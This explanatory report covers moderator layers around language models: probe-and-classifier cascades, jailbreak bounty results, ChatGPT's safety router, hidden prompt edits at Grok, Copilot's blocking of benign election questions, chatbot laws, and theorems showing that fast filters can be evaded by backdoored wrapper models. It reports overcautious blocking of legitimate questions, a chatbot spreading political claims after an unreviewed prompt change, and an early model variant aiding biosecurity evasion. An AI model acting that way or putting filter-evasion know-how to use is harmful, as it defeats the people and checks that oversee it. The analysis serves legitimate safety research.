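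Averaging helps because the two checks tend to make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also let fewer harmful replies through than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute. The team chose the weights on the same data it used for scoring, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

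Training a probe for streaming takes some care, because each label describes a whole exchange and the probe has to judge it token by token. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph of history before one of them turns to something dangerous. Ordinary training would pull the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over 16 tokens and weight the error at token t by

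weight_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k / τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged logit, τ is a constant that they set to 1, and the sum runs over the tokens of the exchange. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can call the opening paragraph harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a great deal of weight, which is appropriate when one alarm is enough to stop the stream.

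Only the company that runs a model can attach a probe to it. A pharmacy that rents its model receives text but not the model's activations, so it has to use text classifiers or rely on the vendor's checks.

### What the published figures measure

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The costs are those of the safeguards alone, with the 2025 design set to 100.

| System | Cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
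|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If that figure still holds, the new system would add less than 1%.

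The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results. Cunningham and colleagues list a rate of 0.073% for the old design in their table, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems have lower rates than the final one. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the first system, which would be a sevenfold improvement, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, whereas the 0.05% is a share of queries.

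A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it gives only an upper limit on false positives. Of a million exchanges, the system would refuse 500, so at most 500 harmless ones would be wrongly refused. That is about the level an input filter needs to keep false alarms from overwhelming the correct flags.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. Each tester tried to find a single method that would get answers to eight dangerous questions. A language model graded the answers against a list of points, and an answer succeeded if it scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and the testers found one after 30 hours.

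When Anthropic says that nobody found a universal jailbreak, it means that no single method succeeded on all eight questions. Elsewhere, the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as a method that works consistently on a majority of the questions in a field. The one vulnerability, which covered at least six of the eight, seems to qualify under that definition. The result is still impressive given the effort involved, but it rules out less than Anthropic's statement suggests.

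It also does not show that the final system is harder to defeat than the ones just before it. At the earlier systems' rate, 198,000 attempts would on average have produced between one and two vulnerabilities, and chance would produce one or none about half the time. The bounty programme found no method that worked on all the questions against the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort. The evidence for the saving in computation is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness.

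### The cost of checking twice

Let c1 be the cost of the first check, c2 the cost of the second, and r the share of exchanges that the first passes on. A share 1 − r costs c1 and the remaining share r costs c1 + c2, so the expected cost of an exchange is

(1 − r)·c1 + r·(c1 + c2) = c1 + r·c2.

Checking twice is cheaper than running the second check on everything as long as c1 is less than (1 − r)·c2.

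In the cascade of two text classifiers, the smaller one used about a third as much compute as the larger and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the larger classifier's compute is c2, the expected total is 0.33·c2 + 0.10·c2 = 0.43·c2. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Further reductions therefore had to come mainly from the first check.

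A probe reduces c1 to nearly zero. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the expected compute is 0.055·c2, roughly an eighth of the previous figure and an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on all traffic. That classifier used about a third as much compute as its predecessor. Together, the two savings imply a 55-fold reduction, more than the 40-fold reduction in the paper, so the formula leaves something out. Perhaps the probe passes on longer exchanges than average.

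With c1 near zero, almost all the cost comes from r and c2. A larger second model isn't always worth the extra cost. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 79.9% on ToxicChat for the 20-billion-parameter version and 79.3% for the 120-billion-parameter version.

The formula says nothing about missed cases. The second check never receives what the first lets through, so if the first passes on a share q1 of the harmful exchanges and the second catches a share q2 of those, the system misses 1 − q1·q2. Suppose that a million exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones and that q2 is 95%:

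| Harmful exchanges passed on | Missed by the probe | Missed by the classifier | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| 70% | 300 | 35 | 335 |

In the last row, the second classifier has only 35 misses, its fewest, but the whole system lets through a third of the harm. An operator who audits only the escalated exchanges wouldn't notice this failure. At the 90% level, if errors were independent, someone who made five separate harmful requests would get at least one harmful reply 54% of the time.

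Making the probe flag less doesn't save much compute, either. Cutting r from 5.5% to 3% saves 2.5% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. It makes sense to set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms, since a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal. For their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a first threshold that flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections.

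### Checks around the leading models of late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity for Fable, the one for general use. The difference between the two products is largely a moderator layer.

When a check is triggered in the current Fable 5.2, a less capable Claude Opus model usually answers instead, with a notice that the model has changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the subjects that cause a switch: offensive cybersecurity, much of dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons) and a narrow set of tasks in AI development. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a web page or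 an attached file can trigger one. If a reply is blocked partway through, the customer still pays for the tokens that had already appeared.

Programmers have to set up the substitute themselves. Otherwise their software receives a "refusal" code instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a second field identifies the classifier responsible. A moderator layer built on top of Fable can use this field to give the customer a sensible message instead of a blank reply.

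These checks stop far more than 0.05% of traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no substitution, so up to 5% could involve one. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a session contains many queries and the checks cover more subjects, but Anthropic also made the checks broad on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends this choice on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Work in virology and toxicology remained off limits.

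OpenAI handles the streaming problem differently. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor the model's activations in higher-risk uses, and the system pauses the stream if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then determines whether the reply resumes or ends. Most users never wait, and if 5.5% of replies paused for two seconds, the average delay across all replies would be about a tenth of a second.

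OpenAI also checks all GPT-6 Astra conversations for biology and cybersecurity in two stages, using a fast classifier followed by a reasoning model. The classifier checks only whether a conversation is about either subject, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for harm from the start. Sorting by subject is simpler, but r then depends on who the users are. Few conversations in a general chat service concern biology, but nearly all conversations in a tool for biologists do, so the reasoning model would have to read almost everything there.

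SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, gave the protected GPT-6 Astra requests that it thought the system should refuse. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also answered fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, 95.3% compared with 99%.

In the system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI says it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when OpenAI's biology classifiers were switched off, while variants with the full production safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. For a few weeks before release, the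 outside checks had compensated for a gap in the model's own training that only a test with the checks switched off could have revealed.

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* advises developers on building such checks. It describes Model Armor, a paid service that screens both prompts and replies, and suggests a second call to a small, cheap Gemini model as a filter. The advice covers Google's platform in general and doesn't describe the checks around Gemini 4.

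### When the same reply helps one reader and harms another

When a filter blocks an accurate reply because of who may be reading it, the layer can show a refusal, trim the reply or have the model rewrite it.

A refusal is the easiest reply to get right because its text is fixed and can't contain anything dangerous, but it is the least useful to either of the pharmacy's customers.

Trimming removes the harmful part of a reply and keeps the rest. Models can learn to do this themselves, and OpenAI scores its models on "safe completion", meaning that a reply passes if it stays within the policy, whether or not it refuses. Trimming works well when the danger lies in the detail. For example, a student can learn how a toxin acts on the body without learning how to produce it. Trimming works badly for the pharmacy, because the sentence that gives the dose also warns the parent not to exceed it. If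 code deletes that sentence, the parent loses the warning that protects the child.

Rewriting can fit the reply to the reader, but it requires another call to the model and another check. It works well for random mistakes. If 10% of the model's drafts contain a wrong dose, and the filter catches 90% of the wrong ones and passes all the correct ones, then requesting new drafts until one passes leaves about 1% of customers with a wrong dose. If the model has been given the wrong leaflet, every draft will be wrong, and the layer will keep requesting drafts until the filter misses an error. The layer therefore needs a limit on attempts, after which a pharmacist takes over or the customer gets a fixed message.

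The pharmacy already has a prewritten reply for a visitor in distress. If the dose flow fails to substitute it, the output filter must do so before the first word appears, because it can't withdraw a dose the visitor has already read.

The hardest case is a visitor who never made the earlier remark, because their conversation is identical to the parent's and no filter can separate them. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI deals with this by vetting users, and approved researchers receive some replies that its filters would block for everyone else. A pharmacy can hardly ask customers to prove they are safe to talk to, so it has to give the visitor and the parent the same reply.

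## Switching models, hidden instructions and what users are told

A pharmacy customer who gets a refusal or a fixed helpline message can see that the assistant has not answered in its usual way. Routing and hidden prompt changes are much harder to notice. Routing sends a message to one of several models based on its content. A hidden prompt change keeps the same model but adds, removes or rewrites instructions in the text around the user's message.

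In the notation of the loop, routing chooses the model:

k = r(u_t, s_t)
y_t = M_k(p_t).

Here r is the rule that picks model k from the message and the session state. A hidden prompt change alters p_t instead. In both cases the user sees only the reply, y_t. If the visitor in distress suddenly gets a more careful reply, the pharmacy may have switched models or added a line such as "this customer may be at risk". Or it may have changed nothing, since the same model words its replies differently from one run to the next.

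An operator can keep the details of a filter confidential and still tell users when the filter has acted. A bank, for example, tells a customer when it has blocked a card without publishing its fraud rules. Similarly, Anthropic shows a notice in the chat when a less capable model takes over from Claude Fable 5.2. At first, OpenAI did not label individual switches made by ChatGPT's safety router, although it had announced the general policy.

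### How users found ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) describes a router that already chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. The company planned to use it for safety too, by soon sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI justified this by saying that reasoning models work through the context before answering and that they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

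Users noticed the switches later that month. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to 27 September, when an investigation posted on X used technical data from the app to show that some messages were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded by the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such conversations. He said the system routed each message separately, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

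"Sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* notes that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch. According to The Decoder, Lex found in tests that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered one, as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Requests for something potentially illegal appeared to go to another model, gpt-5-a-t-mini.

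Critics wanted to know when and why OpenAI was switching them to another model. The Decoder reports that some found the practice patronising and thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. Lex contrasts the practice with a 16 September post in which Sam Altman promised to "treat our adult users like adults".

Many of the complaints concerned GPT-4o. Some users had grown attached to that model and had already called GPT-5 cold when it came out. The router could change the tone of their emotional conversations for a single message and then change it back, with no explanation for either change. Even if the substitute model gave better advice, the conversation became less consistent.

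Naming the model on request is also a weak form of disclosure. Users have to suspect a switch before they ask. Because routing works message by message, the answer may describe the model handling the question rather than the one that wrote the earlier reply. If Lex is right that questions about the model's persona can trigger a switch, asking might itself change which model answers. A language model can also reliably give its own name only if its training or prompt supplied it. The layer's code calls the model, so it could label each reply with that model's name, which would avoid these problems.

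### The October update

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because these messages are so rare, a router could switch many harmless ones by mistake. If it caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then out of a million messages it would correctly switch 450 and wrongly switch about 10,000, or about 22 harmless messages for every correct one. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives.

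Wrongly switching a message to another model harms the user less than wrongly blocking it, because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI could therefore reasonably set a lower threshold for switching than for refusing, provided that the substitute model handles ordinary requests about as well.

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians. It estimates that replies now fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less often than with the version of 15 August. The company also ran difficult tests and asked clinicians to compare the new model with the older GPT-4o:

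| Area | Fewer poor replies in real traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Fewer poor replies in clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Score on hard tests, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates in real traffic, so the first column doesn't show how many poor replies remained. The clinicians found smaller improvements, though they compared against a different model and rated especially difficult conversations. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of their figures.

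OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports further tests with smaller gains. On requests for self-harm instructions, the share of unsafe replies fell 44%, from 19.5% to 11.0%. The company built these tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.

The estimates from real traffic combine the effects of new training and product changes, and the test scores compare two versions of the default model, so neither measures the router by itself. The default model's poor score in August may explain why OpenAI wanted to send distressed users to another model. In an overview of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) explains that when a user has selected automatic mode or a model without reasoning, sensitive parts of a conversation now go to GPT-5 Instant, the updated default model, because it responds faster. A better default model makes switching unnecessary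 for most people, and those who still notice it will mainly be users who chose a different model. It is unclear whether ChatGPT now labels switched replies.

### Instructions the user doesn't see

Every system prompt contains text the user didn't write, and most of it is uncontroversial. Hidden instructions cause problems when they change the assistant's behavior in ways the user would want to know about.

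xAI's chatbot Grok is the plainest case. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI explained that on 14 May an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt on X had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter them without review.

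Changing a prompt takes one edit and can affect every conversation from the next message on, whereas retraining a model takes time and leaves records. Publishing the standing instructions helps outsiders notice changes to them, but outsiders have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Publishing them also doesn't reveal instructions that the layer adds only in certain conversations.

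Anthropic added instructions of that kind to long conversations in 2025. It explained in a published system prompt for Claude that the model might forget its instructions over a long conversation, so Anthropic might add reminders to the end of the user's message. Like the pharmacy's suffix, the reminder arrives inside the user's message, so the model could mistake it for the user's words and reply to it. Such a reply would baffle a user who sees only what they wrote. Users could look up the practice because Anthropic had published it, but they couldn't look up which of their messages had carried a reminder.

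Outsiders often can't tell whether an odd reply comes from the prompt or from training. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of Black popes and Nazi soldiers, and the company blamed tuning meant to show a range of people. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, treat this as fine-tuning, meaning further training of the model itself. A line added to every image request could have produced the same pictures.

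### Election questions in ten languages

Stanusch and colleagues audited Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT from the outside. They tried to distinguish what they call active moderation, where an added layer stops an answer, from passive moderation, where training has made the model itself more restrained. They measured only active moderation, which they recognised by a stock reply such as "Looks like I can't respond to this topic". Copilot followed its stock reply with a suggestion to use Bing. Its web page also contained signs of a separate blocking component, which Microsoft had added in May 2024.

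For the largest test, they wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about that year's European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. Native speakers checked machine translations into German, French, Italian, Polish, Spanish, Dutch, Romanian, Swedish and Greek. A program then asked Copilot every question twice in each of the ten languages, 2,000 queries in all, using the same settings and a Dutch internet address where possible.

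Copilot blocked 93% of the questions asked in English about the European election and 96% of those about the American election. It blocked 23% of the European election questions in Greek and 20% of the American election questions in German. The number of speakers doesn't explain these differences, because German has far more speakers than Polish, yet Copilot blocked a smaller share of questions in German.

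A second test, in five languages, varied only the election-related words in each question. Copilot blocked 91% of the versions with American terms and 72% of those with European ones. In Dutch, the rates were 74% and 39%. A Dutch voter was therefore more likely to get an answer, correct or not, about their own election than about an American one.

The researchers put 100 questions to Gemini and ChatGPT by hand, in five languages. Gemini blocked 98% of them, while ChatGPT blocked hardly any. One of ChatGPT's answers wrongly stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

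Stanusch and colleagues conclude that strict, consistent blocking is better than ChatGPT's approach. The evidence is stronger for consistency than for strictness. The study doesn't measure how many of the blocked answers would have been wrong, and a citizen might reasonably ask most of the blocked questions. Blocking all of them protects voters from false answers but also denies them correct ones.

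A stock reply is good evidence of an added layer but not proof, because developers can also train a model to give a fixed sentence. The method can't detect silent interventions. If Copilot had sent election questions to another model or added a warning to the prompt, the audit would have counted the reply as unmoderated.

Three months later the team repeated part of the test by hand. Copilot's block rate on European questions had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Copilot now treated the four rechecked languages more alike, but only because it blocked so little in any of them. The researchers discovered the change by chance. A user who got the stock reply in the summer knew that Copilot had declined to answer, but had no way to know that the rule later changed or that Copilot might not have blocked the same question in German.

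### What the law requires of companion chatbots

Several American states now regulate chatbots that can act as companions. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts 12 states with some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. New York and California have each passed two important ones:

| Law | Start | Suicidal statements | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect them, and referral to crisis services | Not a human: at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours |
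| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A published protocol, with referral to crisis services | For known minors, every three hours: take a break, and not a human |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | For minors, no replies that promote or facilitate suicide | None specified |
| California, Adam's Law | Main duties 1 July 2027 | For minors, referral and extra steps if a threat is imminent | For minors, periodic notice that the chatbot is AI |

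New York's Article 47 is the most explicit about detection. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars operators from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal statements. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines AI companions as systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

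*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must publish details of their suicide protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, without identifying users. That number will not include cases the systems failed to detect. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

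Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law and that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. However, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives operators a choice when the threat is credible and imminent. They must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, when this is safe, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. An operator that notifies a parent must also tell the child.

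Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion has no delayed start, and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January. The reminders still apply in December 2026, but they will lapse for the first half of 2027 unless something else requires them.

New York's Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe" features for minors. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) also requires operators to withhold these features from anyone whose age they haven't checked by an approved method. One banned feature is using information about a user's health or personal life from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. A safety summary carries this kind of information from one conversation to the next. California's default ban on long-term memory exempts information needed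 for a child's safety. Article 48 has no such exception, so an operator in New York might be barred from using a teenager's earlier remark about suicide.

The pharmacy's assistant is exempt from SB 243 because it only does customer service. Article 48 has a narrower exemption, which requires that the assistant be unable to respond on other topics, so the pharmacy could lose it if its topic filter lets too much through. Without the exemption, even "I'm sorry things are so hard" might count as suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

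None of the four laws requires an operator to disclose that another model has answered or that the layer has added instructions to a prompt. They require operators to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and, in California, to publish the general protocol. The rule about telling a child that a parent is being notified comes closest to requiring notice of a particular intervention. General consumer protection law may still apply to operators that conceal what the layer does. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

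### Telling users when the layer acts

The best reason to tell users about an intervention is that they may be able to correct a mistake. A novelist who learns that a safety check moved a scene to another model can explain that the character is fictional, or switch to a different tool. Without a notice, the novelist may think that the assistant has become worse or that the request was unclear.

Disclosure also exposes errors the operator hasn't found. Users needed access to technical data to discover how broadly ChatGPT's router was acting, and researchers needed 2,000 queries to discover Copilot's differences between languages. If every switch were labelled, ordinary users could report the ones that made no sense. People who have chosen and perhaps paid for a particular model also have a fair claim to know when they aren't getting it.

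Notices can help people evade the filter, because each one gives immediate feedback to anyone testing it. A refusal gives the same feedback, and a sudden change in style may too. An operator can disclose that a check acted without revealing the threshold or the words that triggered it. Anthropic shows such notices for biology and cybersecurity, where determined misuse is a greater worry than in most conversations about feelings. If an operator finds that a notice is helping attackers, it could try making the notice less specific before removing it.

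The objection about people in distress is harder to answer. Someone who has just said they see no point in going on may take "a safety system has flagged your message" as an accusation, or as proof that nobody wants to listen. They might stop talking, or hide how they feel next time. A false alarm could also upset someone who was only describing a bad day.

The effect of telling users about a switch depends largely on wording and placement. The reply should come first and respond to what the person wrote. A small label underneath, such as "A different model wrote this reply", is accurate and doesn't judge the user, and those who want the reason can open it. If the switch isn't disclosed, a user in distress who notices the change of voice may feel abandoned, and may be less willing to confide in the assistant again if they later discover that the company concealed it.

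An operator could test this by showing the label to half of the users whose messages it switches and comparing how many in each group continue the conversation, open the helpline link or complain. Clinicians should help design the test, and the operator should stop it early if the label seems to drive people away.

Operators can publish standing instructions on a public page with a record of changes, since the moderator layer adds text to every prompt and disclosing it each time would be pointless. Users should be told at the time if an intervention specific to their conversation changes which model or person answers, withholds something or sends information to another person. Thresholds and word lists can stay confidential, but an independent auditor should be able to examine them.

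When the pharmacy's layer replaces the dose with its prewritten helpline message, it could add "This is a standard message from Linden Pharmacy" underneath, with a button to reach a pharmacist. The visitor would then know that the message wasn't written specifically for them and that a person was available.

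## Whether safety can be placed outside the model

A moderator layer can correct a model's judgement in particular cases, as when the pharmacy's code replaces a dose with a helpline message. A stronger claim is that a capable model with doubtful judgement becomes safe once a separate layer supplies the judgement. If that were true, a company could rent the most powerful model on the market without knowing whether it was safe, and rely on the layer for safety.

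### The case for a separate layer

The best arguments that safety can be placed outside the model are practical. People can inspect a layer's rules and correct them the same day. Retraining a model takes far longer, so companies often respond to a newly discovered weakness by filtering out the messages that exploit it, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains.

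A layer also lets each operator set its own limits. A pharmacy and a hospital ward could use the same model, and only the ward would let it discuss doses above those on the leaflet. When the vendor retires the model, both can apply their rules to its successor, although they should retest the rules.

Outsiders can run a layer too. A regulator with no access to a company's model could, in principle, require the company to use a filter that the regulator had tested.

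### Four premises

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that no arrangement of this kind can be safe in general. The team includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award. Their main argument has four premises:

1. The filter runs much faster than the model. A filter as slow as the model would be expensive, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.
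2. The filter can't see inside the model. Its developers may send the model test prompts while they train the filter, but in use the filter reads only text.
3. Harmless prompts are varied. In technical terms they have high entropy, which means that nobody could predict the next one in detail.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle conceals a message that is quick to lock away but takes a set amount of computing to recover. The steps have to follow one another, so extra processors don't shorten the wait.

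The filter also has to let harmless prompts through, since a filter that rejected everything would be perfectly safe and useless.

### What the theorems state

The theorem on input filters assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any program G that generates varied, harmless prompts, there are another prompt generator G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, but no input filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish them from the prompts of G.

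A filter in this position will block nearly the same share of harmless prompts as harmful ones at any setting.

The formal version makes "significantly faster" precise. If the model takes about t steps to produce a token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a million, the limit would be around a thousand steps. In the formal version, M′ also almost always behaves exactly like an ordinary model on prompts from G, so testing it on everyday messages would reveal nothing.

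Ball and colleagues also describe two attacks on slower, more powerful input filters. They prove that these attacks defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The attacks use standard encryption instead of time-lock puzzles, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key.

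The theorem on output filters has different assumptions, including that time-lock puzzles exist. Under these assumptions, for every model M there are a model M′ of similar speed and a measure of harm H′ such that the outputs of M′ are harmful according to H′, but no efficient output filter can distinguish them from the outputs of M, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

This result drops the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model and assumes instead that the harm is hard to recognise. H′ stands for what happens in the world after someone acts on the text. Neither the model nor the filter has access to it, and working it out may take far more computing power than either has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from clients with certain characteristics. They accept that an output filter is easy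 to build where harm is easy to recognise.

Much of what the pharmacy wants to catch is easy to recognise. If a reply gives ten times the dose on the leaflet, code can detect the error with one comparison. But if nothing in the conversation suggests that the correct dose would harm a particular reader, more computing won't reveal the danger.

The last theorem concerns filters that may rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. It assumes a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a text, that survives a certain class of edits, E. For any varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a G′ and an M′ such that prompts from G′ still cause harm after an efficient filter makes any edits from E. The result therefore covers only rewrites that the watermark survives, and no known watermark survives them all. The theorem does not cover a layer that replaces the customer's wording with one of its own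 prewritten requests.

### Some model, not every model

Under the theorem on input filters, some model defeats every fast outside filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, that this doesn't show that a particular deployed model is open to attack. The model in the theorem, M′, is an ordinary model inside a specially built wrapper, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived.

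A later version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) defends its reliance on a single counterexample. It argues that an outside body can't see the internals of the models it oversees, so the body needs a filter that works on all of them, and one counterexample is enough to show that no such filter exists. This is a good argument against a regulator's filter, but a weaker one against a developer that filters a model it trained itself. The developer's filter has to work on only that model, and the developer has some reason to believe that nobody has built a wrapper like the counterexample's into it.

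The later version also includes a small experiment with two filters from 2024, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. The researchers used each filter to check 1,097 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and then to check the replies from models that others had altered to answer such prompts. With Llama Guard 2, between 20% and 23% of the prompts passed the first check and produced a reply that passed the second, depending on the model, compared with between 66% and 71% with ShieldGemma.

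That result mainly shows that the filters were weak. A poorly trained filter can miss a plainly worded request however much computing time it has. Prompts that exploited the difference in computing power usually passed the input filters more often, which is closer to what the theorem predicts. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers had exploited the same difference in several commercial assistants, so the problem also affects models that weren't specially built.

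The results hold for systems that meet their premises, and designers can choose to violate some of those premises. Quanta Magazine therefore goes too far in concluding that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

### How much faster, and how varied

Because of its speed premise, the formal theorem does not cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's computing time, t. As t grows, a tenth of t eventually exceeds t^ε for any ε below 1. Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability. Doing so may be wise, but the proof doesn't show that it is necessary.

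They illustrate the gap with parameter counts, comparing Llama Guard 4's 12 billion with the much larger GPT-5 and Gemini. But solving a time-lock puzzle depends on how many consecutive steps a filter can take, which isn't the same as how large it is. A small guard model that reasons for thousands of tokens might take more consecutive steps than a large model that answers at once. The extra reasoning would add delay, as it does when OpenAI runs a reasoning model on flagged messages.

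Later papers have built on the speed premise without examining it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters as limited to fast decisions based on fairly shallow analysis, and as unable to simulate long chains of reasoning. That is true of most filters because operators want quick replies, but gpt-oss-safeguard already reasons about each message it reads. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites computational barriers to input and output filtering to support its claim that monitoring can't reliably detect harm. The barriers are real in the worst case, but the claim needs separate evidence about the models operators use and the attacks they face.

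Designers can also violate the premise that harmless prompts are varied. If the pharmacy's customers choose from 64 buttons, each choice has at most six bits of entropy, far too little for the proof to work. A written flow has a similar effect if the code passes only a label such as "ask about dose" to the model that writes the reply. But the model that assigns the label still reads the customer's own words, so the theorem could apply to that step. Buttons avoid this problem but would prevent customers from asking anything the pharmacy hadn't foreseen.

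### Whether the puzzles still hold

The puzzle in the proof requires computing

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes, r is a random number below n, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Everyone else has to square the number t times in a row, as far as anyone knows. Cryptographers have long relied on this but have never proved it.

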